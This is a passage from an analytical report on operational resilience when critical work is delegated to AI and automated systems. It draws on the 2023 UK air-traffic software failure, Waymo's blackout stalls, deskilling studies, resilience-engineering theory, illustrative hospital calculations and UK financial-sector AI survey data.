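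Staff couldn't keep up with the work, so NERL and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reduced it. They limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m., 60 from 12.20 p.m. and 30 from 1 p.m. NERL began to ease the limits at 3.24 p.m. and lifted the last of them at 6.03 p.m. The review panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, some of whom had trouble for days, and the total cost was probably £75 million to £100 million. Limiting demand works only when the demand can wait. Eurocontrol couldn't hold back aircraft that had already taken off, and a hospital can postpone a hip replacement but not the arrival of emergency patients.

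The team spent much of the outage finding the right person. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so it stopped the software again after every restart. An engineer on call at home took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart that nobody could do remotely. The team waited more than three hours before asking for a design expert and more than four before contacting Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Quicker escalation can help as much as extra staff. In the hospital example, shortening the outage from eight hours to four raises the limit from 20% to 30%, the same increase as doubling the staff's spare capacity.

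NERL told the panel that covering 80% of the automatic work by hand would take about 200 more people, working in shifts day and night for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if they prevented the whole loss, the savings would cover their cost only if such a failure occurred at least once every seven to nine years. NERL also argued that so much manual entry would cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that full manual cover was not justified, but recommended that NERL look for smaller improvements that would delay or reduce flight restrictions.

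### When hundreds of cars ask for help

In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, an automated system kept running but the people supporting it could not keep up. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

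The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., it said, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

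Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the rest. The total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights because it includes stops for ordinary traffic and congestion. But under the commission's two-minute threshold, a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one, and Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted.

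*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new trips doesn't clear the cars already on the road. The city thinks its count is too low because its workers had more urgent things to do than write reports.

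The power cut also reduced the city's capacity to help. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to stop and move a Waymo car. A hospital could face the same problem if a flu epidemic caused errors in its AI model and kept its nurses at home. In the formula, μ would fall just when the hospital needed it to be high.

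A small remote team can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. Waymo has not published the number or length of the requests, so the frequencies in this example are invented. Suppose each car needs one minute of help every two hours. The fleet then keeps 25 agents busy on average, and 70 are plenty. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars need a minute of help every ten minutes, those cars alone need 80 agents, and the queue keeps growing until the requests stop. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a public hearing in March 2026, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, so nobody outside the company can say how many agents were available on the night.

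Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change should prevent the same queue from forming without adding people, but it also means fewer human checks in the conditions Waymo introduced them for. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agents used to stop a car from making a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed either.

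### How automation wears down the people who replace it

So far μ has been a fixed number, but automation can lower it. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process takes away the practice people need to run it. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, but after years of only watching the controls, the same person may overshoot and have to correct the result. When the automation fails, something is usually wrong with the process too, so the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

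Bainbridge similarly argued that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the work by hand. A hospital that introduces an AI triage system may likewise lose little capacity for the first few years, while the nurses who once did all the triage are still on staff.

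People also need time to take over. Operators of manual plants often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. If the hospital's staff need half an hour before they can make their first decision, the eight-hour limit falls only from 20% to 19.4%, because they can catch up later. But they can't serve as a backup for tasks that can't wait half an hour.

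Having people watch the automation doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. People also can't check each decision in real time if the computer decides faster than they do and uses more information. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The British flight-plan software did, unlike a language model that gives a confident wrong answer.

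She recommended that operators practice by hand during each shift or, where that was impossible, on a simulator. Because a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators so rarely have to step in. Practice during the shift can also lead to more errors if the system makes better decisions than the staff. If nurses did 5% of the hospital's triage without the model so that they could still take over when it failed, they might make errors in that 5% that the model would have avoided.

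### Experiments on taking over

Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with examples but does not measure the effect. Later researchers tested it by giving people different amounts of automatic help and then taking it away. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the main result as the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls further. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

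The evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included monitoring and decision-making with automatic support. For each experiment, the researchers calculated the rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1, between degree of automation and performance. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when people had to go back to doing the task by hand (−0.34) and with less awareness of the situation (−0.29). These declines seemed most likely when a system chose the action as well as interpreting information. In the hospital, this is the difference between a model that reports poor kidney function and one that selects the dose.

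The evidence that automation improves routine performance is stronger than the evidence that it makes people worse at taking over manually. Only nine of the experiments measured the return to manual work, while sixteen measured routine performance, and the individual results varied widely. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, so the hospital can't use the meta-analysis to predict whether its staff would work at half speed or at nine-tenths.

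It is also uncertain whether the effect holds for experts at work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), considered the evidence weak for complex jobs. They tested professional operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and Onnasch's group replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect. The disagreement matters here because hospital staff are more like those operators than like laboratory volunteers. Halving μ in the example is therefore a cautious assumption, which a hospital should replace with a measurement from its own drills.

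### Evidence that skills fade

Studies of pilots suggest that some skills last much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Most of the work that AI does in a hospital is mental work of this kind. The study was small and tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost.

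The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out such growths. It looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

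The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also can't separate lost skill from lost attention, since doctors used to a prompt may search less carefully without one. Either would have the same effect on patients at a hospital whose AI has just stopped. If staff capacity fell by a fifth instead of a half, the eight-hour limit in the example would be 18%, though the formula counts only the speed of work, and a lower detection rate is a loss of quality.

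People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But the experiment covered one short session with one library, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or appear in people who already knew the work.

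### What happens when the tool is withdrawn

Two studies looked at people who lost their AI tools in ordinary work. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023 as a natural experiment. It followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT remained available. Losing access reduced the Italian programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%.

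The average fall of 6.4% covers all the Italian programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had relied on it and the others were unaffected, the users' output would have fallen by about 26%. Output means the number of new projects and changes to code, which is a poor measure of quality. The ban also came only months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have forgotten how to work without it. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. It found no significant overall effect on output, and some improvement among less experienced programmers. Bonabi's group argue that four days is too short to see the effect on work that takes weeks, but the first few days matter most when people have to take over from a failed system.

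In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Ten people completed the study. They put off some tasks until they could use the tool again, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. They often underestimated how long work would take by hand, and some rearranged their schedules or worked overtime. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the model. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

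The study is too small to give rates. All ten participants knew when the four days would end, six of them were students, and nobody's safety depended on their work. Oh and colleagues also warn against treating the difficulties as a loss of skill, because the participants had organised their work around instant help. A similar hospital would overestimate how much work its staff could take over if it asked them how long the work would take by hand. It would get a better figure by switching the model off for a few hours on a quiet day and counting the staff's decisions and errors.

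### The cost of using less automation

The formula leaves out the harm that a limit on the system's share of the work can do. If the system makes fewer mistakes than people, giving people more of the work will harm patients on every ordinary day to protect them on a few bad ones. People's failures are also correlated. Doctors trust the same guidelines, a whole night shift gets tired at the same hours, and an epidemic can put many nurses off work together. Human work is therefore not a safe baseline, and the hospital should compare the harm from human work and from the system in the same unit, such as deaths per year.

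Suppose that errors would kill 100 patients a year if people made all of the example hospital's decisions, and 60 if the system made them. In a year without outages, full automation then prevents 40 deaths, or 0.4 for each percentage point of the work automated. Suppose too that one in 100 unmade decisions beyond the tolerable backlog of 400 leads to a death. An eight-hour outage at full automation leaves (500 − 50) × 8 = 3,600 decisions unmade. Of these, 3,200 exceed the tolerable backlog, so 32 patients die.

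| Share held by the system | Deaths prevented in a year without outages | Deaths caused by an eight-hour outage | Net deaths prevented a year, one outage in five years | Net deaths prevented a year, two outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 17.6 | −4 |
| 100% | 40 | 32 | 33.6 | −24 |

Each percentage point of automation above 20% prevents 0.4 deaths a year and causes 0.4 deaths in every outage, so the break-even point is one eight-hour outage a year. If outages are rarer than that, the 20% limit causes more deaths than it prevents. With one outage every five years, the limit would result in about 26 more deaths a year than full automation. If the system prevented only ten deaths a year instead of 40, the break-even point would be one outage every four years.

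The calculation should also include correlated human errors. If mistaken guidelines and staff shortages killed another ten patients a year when people made all the decisions, and the system avoided these deaths, the break-even point would rise to 1.25 outages a year. The hospital should count only the errors that the system avoids, because a model trained on the mistaken guidelines would repeat the doctors' errors.

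Silent failures, by contrast, favor automating a smaller share of decisions. A fault that makes 2% of decisions wrong for 30 days produces 7,200 wrong decisions at full automation. If one in 100 of these is fatal, 72 patients die, compared with about 14 at a share of 20%. Even if the system never had an outage, one such fault every 21 months would cancel the advantage of full automation over the 20% limit. The result therefore depends heavily on how often silent faults occur and how long they last, which hospitals rarely know.

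Adding up average deaths also treats 32 deaths in one night as no worse than 32 spread over a year. Some people would accept that, while others would make sacrifices to avoid the disaster, because it could also overwhelm the emergency services or destroy trust in the hospital. The calculation also assumes that the risk in each uncovered decision stays the same however long the backlog grows. If the risk rises as exhausted staff fall further behind, the best share may be between 20% and 100%.

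The same method gives a rough answer for Waymo. At the hearing in March 2026, a company representative claimed that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the city, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If human drivers would have 25 such crashes a year over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have three, preventing 22. If a blackout like December's happened once every five years, the cars would have to cause as much harm each time as 110 serious crashes to cancel that benefit. The city's filing describes long delays to emergency vehicles but no resulting deaths or injuries, so on these figures the cars prevent much more harm than they cause. However, the 88% is the company's own figure, and the city is more worried about a larger fleet in a larger emergency, such as an earthquake in which stalled cars block evacuation routes.

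The hospital could also divide the other 80% of its decisions among several unrelated systems that were just as accurate. It would still prevent the full 40 deaths a year, and it would lose less of its work in any one failure.

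## What resilience engineering says about fixed limits

Whoever sets any of these limits has to decide beforehand which failures to prepare for. Resilience engineering studies how organisations keep working when something happens that they didn't plan for. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it continues to perform as required. If no plan covers every event, a limit on one system's share of the work could give false confidence.

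David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, distinguishes several meanings of resilience in *Four concepts for resilience* (2015). One is robustness, the ability to withstand the faults that designers expected. Another is the ability to adapt when a surprise goes beyond those faults. A second data centre makes the hospital robust against a fire in the first, but if the model starts misreading ages, the hospital depends on staff who can notice the problem and reorganise their work.

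Money spent on one kind of resilience can reduce another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder. Similarly, if the hospital buys a second data centre, it might not have enough money left for nurses who could take over after any kind of failure.

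### Graceful extensibility

Every person, team or hospital has limited resources, so each can handle only a limited range of events. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events go beyond that range. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to keep working beyond the range by bringing in new people, methods and priorities, as an emergency department does after a major accident. The edge of that range moves as conditions change, and people tend to think they are further from it than they are.

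Woods describes three ways this ability fails. Problems can grow faster than people respond, as when Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its remote staff could handle them. Groups can protect themselves at each other's expense, as when a full ward refuses patients, who then have to wait in the emergency department. People can also explain away evidence that a method no longer works, and so keep using it.

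Extending the range usually requires help from neighbours, since no unit has enough capacity to handle every surprise alone. Woods's theory doesn't deal specifically with neighbours that depend on the same AI system, but the consequence is easy to calculate. The hospital in the earlier example had 500 critical decisions an hour, staff who could make 50, and a tolerable backlog of 400. It could let one system hold 20% of the work and survive an eight-hour outage. Suppose four nearby hospitals could each take another 25 decisions an hour, but only if their own systems were working.

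| Neighbours that use the same AI system | Decisions an hour that people can take over | Largest share for an eight-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 40% |
| Two | 100 | 30% |
| All four | 50 | 20% |

If the hospital counted on its neighbours and set the share at 40%, an outage at all five hospitals would leave it with a backlog of 1,200 decisions, three times what it can tolerate. Its safe share could also fall from 40% to 35%, with no change at the hospital itself, because a neighbour signed a contract with the hospital's vendor.

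The evidence for Woods's theory consists mostly of case studies. In *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (2021), Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues compared the theory with records of the V250, a high-speed train that failed soon after it entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels. They found 21 of the 24 patterns they looked for. The test is weak because one researcher classified all the evidence, they considered no rival theory, and some of the patterns, such as uncertainty about where the limits lie, would fit almost any failed project.

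The case is still a useful warning about backups. The existing train service on the route ended when the V250 service began on 9 December 2012. By 17 January, after repeated breakdowns and after one train lost a base plate because of ice, the operators had withdrawn every V250 and had no fallback ready. A hospital would take the same risk if it disbanded its triage team in the week its AI system started work.

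### How a share drifts past the safe limit

Organisations are more likely to hand most of their critical work to one system gradually, through decisions that each look reasonable, than in a single decision. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why such a process tends to end in danger. Managers want to save money and workers want to save effort. Both try small changes and keep the ones that help, so the work moves steadily towards the boundary of safe operation.

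Backups can hide this movement. If a plant has several defences against an accident, weakening one has no visible effect, and the person who weakens it may not know that someone else has weakened another. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Lorries were overloaded, the ship took too many passengers, and managers rushed the crew and moved the ship to a port where it had to dock differently. Different people made these decisions to keep costs down, and none of them could easily see the combined danger.

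An AI system's share could grow in the same way. Suppose the system starts by making 10% of the hospital's decisions. Each year, departments hand over another 2%, and the hospital leaves a few posts empty, which reduces the staff's spare capacity by five decisions an hour.

| Year | Share held | Decisions an hour that staff can take over | Largest share for an eight-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
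| 0 | 10% | 50 | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 40 | 18% |
| 4 | 18% | 30 | 16% |
| 6 | 22% | 20 | 14% |

The hospital exceeds its safe limit in the fourth year. If it had adopted a fixed ceiling of 20% at the start, it would still be within that ceiling in the fifth year, when the safe limit had fallen to 15%. It might also have had no outage to warn it. If eight-hour outages happen once every five years on average, there is a 45% chance of none in the first four years.

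*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift in the design of Boeing's 737 MAX. The plane's MCAS software, which could push the nose down, began as a minor function for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

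Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to companies that develop AI, arguing that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. The same reasoning fits an organisation that keeps handing tasks to an automated system because nothing has gone wrong so far. But their cases are famous disasters, which can show how drift happens but, as they acknowledge, not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations may stop drifting before they fail, and nobody investigates them.

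### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings. The operators had trained for expected faults but not for that combination.

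Moving more tasks to one AI model can increase both interactive complexity and coupling, because the tasks can affect each other through shared data or training and people have less time to step in if several stop together. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to show how its parts interact. For example, four tasks that share a model are not tightly coupled if they exchange no information and can all wait until tomorrow. Perrow's argument is therefore a better reason to limit urgent, connected tasks than to limit the total share of tasks given to one model.

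Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that good management can prevent such accidents. They studied air traffic control, electricity companies and American aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few disasters. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists constant attention to possible failures, reluctance to simplify, and commitment to resilience among these organisations' principles, and proposes similar habits for AI safety researchers. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, says these organisations would be less reliable without people who can adapt to changing situations.

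This reply gives little support for assigning AI a large share of the work. If reliability comes from experienced people who notice trouble early, an organisation that gives most of their work to a model may lose what made it reliable. Air traffic controllers can also reduce the number of flights, as they did during the 2023 failure, while many organisations can't reduce their workload in this way. Even in air traffic control, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between theory and practice.

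Engineers at MIT have criticised both schools. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object to narrow definitions and to the confusion of reliability with safety. A prescription checker that never crashes but always uses the wrong dose table is reliable but unsafe. In a related paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

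### The argument against a fixed ceiling

Neither Woods nor Rasmussen was writing about a ceiling on AI's share of work, but their ideas can be combined into an argument against one:

1. An organisation doesn't know all the failures that could disable its system.
2. The amount of work its people can take over changes from day to day.
3. Once it has a ceiling, it will tend to operate right up to it.
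4. A fixed ceiling therefore can't keep it safe, and it should build up its ability to adapt instead.

The claim about unknown failures is well supported. Moerman and colleagues found that trial running could never fully reproduce normal train service. Another type of train in their study suddenly began to fail after a week of operation. But not knowing the causes weakens limits calculated from failure probabilities more than limits based on takeover capacity. A hospital whose staff can replace the model for eight hours doesn't need to know why it stopped, though a three-day outage or a silent fault lasting a month could still surprise it.

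Staff capacity also changes from day to day. If staff can take over 75 decisions an hour on a good day and 25 on a bad one, the safe share for an eight-hour outage varies between 25% and 15%. A ceiling of 20% is then too strict on some days and too loose on others. This is a reason to adjust the ceiling, as Britain's grid operator adjusts its largest possible loss, but not necessarily to abolish it. To adjust it, the hospital would need tasks that it could move back to people at short notice.

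Rasmussen's work supports the third claim. He warns that when engineers add a safety margin, people usually adapt and use it up, citing radar and anti-lock brakes. They can end up less safe than before if the new design leaves less room to recover from a mistake. But Rasmussen describes the same movement towards the boundary in organisations that have no number to aim for, so removing the ceiling wouldn't stop it.

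He proposes making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it, which he thinks may be safer than a wide margin that erodes under pressure. A ceiling could serve as that boundary if the hospital recalculated it whenever staffing changed. So although the three premises show that a fixed number is not enough, an organisation may still be safer with one than without one.

The conflict between fixed limits and adaptation may be exaggerated. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) criticises Erik Hollnagel, another leading figure in resilience engineering, for contrasting his approach with a kind of safety engineering that bears little or no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years. The electricity rules, for example, combine planning limits with hourly decisions by people who watch the grid.

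### Why a crude ceiling may still help

The ability to adapt is easy to cut because it looks like waste on an ordinary day. Woods warns that people elsewhere in an organisation can miss the need for it and unintentionally remove the resources it depends on. It is also hard to defend with figures. The theory's central quantity is capacity for manoeuvre, the unused part of a unit's ability to respond, and Moerman and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet measure it. A manager who can show that removing five nurses saves £250,000 a year will usually win against a colleague who can only say that the nurses might be needed.

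A ceiling gives that colleague a definite limit to cite. It would also require people who want to delegate more to show that staff could still take over. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, according to Barkett and colleagues, pressure to keep to the launch schedule had reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe.

This protection fails if the rule caps only the share, because the hospital in the drift example could still keep cutting staff for five years. The rule should either set a minimum for spare staff capacity as well or state the permitted share as a multiple of that capacity.

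*When Not to Automate* (2026) illustrates another weakness of simple thresholds. Its method scores each job on several scales from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more on a scale counts against full automation. A loan-approval job that has no manual fallback and has three other systems depending on it scores only about 0.61 for loss of resilience, so it passes that test. A combined check still flags the job, and the method assigns it to a mix of people and AI because its regulatory risk is high. A threshold for each job also doesn't by itself limit how many jobs run on one model.

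A ceiling is also needed so that staff can safely switch the system off when they suspect a silent fault. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that it should be survivable to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure during an AI emergency. The same applies to a single hospital. In the earlier example, an eight-hour outage would kill 32 patients if the system made all the decisions, but none if it made 20% of them.

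Suppose staff suspect a fault that makes 2% of decisions wrong, and one in 100 of those wrong decisions is fatal. If the system handled all the work, the fault would kill about 2.4 patients a day. Shutting the system down for eight hours to repair it would do as much harm as leaving the fault in place for 13 days, so staff would have good reason to hesitate. If the system handled only 20% of the work, they could shut it down on the first suspicion, provided that rechecking its past decisions could wait. The difference between the two cases would be smaller if staff could identify the affected task and switch off only that one.

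### Withdrawal drills

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes temporarily removing an AI tool to test whether work continues safely. Woods describes a similar practice already used by some internet companies, which cause small failures in live services, even at important times, and then study the response without blaming anyone. He thinks this teaches people to recognise trouble, coordinate and decide what to save first, but he reports no measurements of its effect on later outages.

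A drill mainly provides an estimate of takeover capacity, which is required in every formula for a safe share. Drills should cover a night shift and a busy day, because testing only on a quiet morning would set the limit too high. They must also be safe to run. At a share of 20%, a one-hour drill leaves about 50 decisions waiting. At full automation it leaves 450, more than the tolerable backlog of 400, so the hospital can't safely rehearse even a one-hour outage. It could instead keep the model running with its answers hidden from staff, and release them if staff fell too far behind.

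Switching the model off tests how staff respond to an outage but not to a silent failure. To test their response to a silent failure, the hospital has to plant wrong answers and see what staff do. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) recommends measuring how well people maintain the quality of their work under a defined AI fault, instead of how much they rely on the AI. Someone who ignores all the AI's advice will avoid the planted errors but miss useful corrections, so a good test includes both.

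The same paper reports evidence on how to help people handle unreliable advice. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) found that making an automated system more transparent improved people's decisions about when to use it. Feedback designed to correct their level of trust added little. In another 2025 study, people were less easily misled by AI advice when they had asked for it. A hospital could therefore try showing the model's opinion only when a pharmacist requests it. These results are about the tool's design and don't show that drills prepare people for its failure.

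*Human Resilience in the AI Era* notes that the benefits of resilience training can shrink by the time researchers retest people, so one drill is unlikely to be enough.

### Indicators, staged updates and manual tasks

Woods wants organisations to monitor how close they are to running out of capacity. Moerman and colleagues recommend making this a performance indicator, though they don't provide a way to measure it. For an outage, the hospital could use the time until its backlog becomes intolerable. This is the largest tolerable backlog divided by the rate at which the backlog grows, which is the number of decisions lost each hour minus the number staff can make. If the hospital can tolerate a backlog of 400 and staff can make 50 decisions an hour, the time is eight hours when the system's share of decisions is 20%, 2.7 hours at 40% and 53 minutes at 100%.

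A manager could compare this figure with the usual repair time. If sickness halved the staff's spare capacity, the figure would fall from eight hours to 5.3, and the hospital could call in more people or take some tasks off the system that day. The indicator makes the boundary visible, as Rasmussen recommended, but it depends on figures from drills and gives no warning of silent faults.

Staged updates reduce the share of decisions that one bad update can affect. Suppose the model makes 40% of the hospital's decisions and the hospital moves a quarter of that work at a time to each new version. An update that stops the model immediately would stop 10% of all decisions, well within the 20% limit. The old and new versions could still fail together for other reasons, such as a server fault. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. The trains that failed after a week would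 have passed a three-day trial. OpenAI's April 2025 update had gone through a trial with a small group of users, who liked it.

Keeping some tasks manual preserves the skill and the people needed in an emergency. Tasks that can't wait, such as triage, are the most suitable, because a person already doing the work needs no time to take over. Staff could also rotate, so that every nurse does triage without the model on one shift in ten. The studies of colonoscopy and programming give a reason to try this, but they measured what people lose when they use AI and did not test whether regular manual practice prevents the loss.

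A hospital group could test that by choosing half its wards at random to do one manual shift a month. It could then withdraw the model from all the wards for an hour without warning and compare how many decisions staff made in the two sets of wards, and how many were wrong.

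## How much critical work AI systems hold today and what regulators require

Measuring how much critical work a whole sector has given to AI is hard because every organisation would have to answer the same questions. The best figures come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026.

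### What the British survey counts

Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators cautioned against comparing these figures directly, because the mix of firms and the scope of the survey had changed. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and property, and 16% across the economy, had adopted AI. Larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI, so a survey that includes many large banks will give a much higher figure.

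The table compares the main results with those in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 respondents. Most of the detailed results for 2026 come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% | Firms with any AI in use |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% | Systems, whatever their size |
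| Highly material AI systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% | Systems that firms rate as high-impact |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% | Links between firms and providers |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% | Links between firms and providers |

The biggest change is in the systems that firms rate as highly material, for reasons such as the number of customers a system affects or the damage it could do to the firm's finances. In 2024, a supplier's system was about as likely to be highly material as one a firm had built itself. In 2026 it was about 1.8 times as likely, since suppliers provided 39% of all systems but 53% of the highly material ones. A few firms may account for much of this change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, ten respondents had 62% of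 all the highly material systems.

The figures for cloud and model providers count links between firms and providers, so a bank that uses a provider for one internal chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs its payments there. They also don't show how many firms one failure would affect. In 2024, the regulators asked each firm to name its top three cloud providers. Each of the three largest providers served an average of 73% of the firms if every firm named three, but about 24% if every firm named only one.

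In 2024, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In 2026, 2% of firms, or about two of the 105, had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't show whether autonomy changed, because the first counts uses and the second counts firms. Many more firms gave agents narrower roles. DIGIT reports that 80% used them to support human decisions, 46% let them act within fixed rules, and 22% let them act if a person approved certain steps. No more than 9% used agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to do so within a year.

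### Why use is not the same as dependence

None of these figures gives the share of critical work held, because they are percentages of firms, AI systems or supplier links, not critical tasks. Suppose a bank has 100 critical tasks, and outside suppliers provide the AI for 53% of those that use AI. Suppliers' systems do about 5% of the bank's critical work by number of tasks if ten tasks use AI, and about 48% if ninety do. The bank would report 53% to the regulators in both cases.

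A system's autonomy is also a poor guide to how much an organization depends on it. Suppose a bank's model sorts 12,000 suspicious payments a day, and analysts make the final decision on each. The regulators would class this as decision support, the least autonomous kind of agent. But if the model stopped, the analysts might get through only 3,000 a day. A fully autonomous agent that books meeting rooms, on the other hand, could stop for a week without harming anyone.

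A regulator measuring dependence has to ask how much of the work people or other systems could do if the AI stopped, and how long the rest could wait. The 2026 survey comes closest to measuring this in its results on cloud computing. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many of their cloud providers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but that only a minority had tested exit plans, which set out how to move the work elsewhere.

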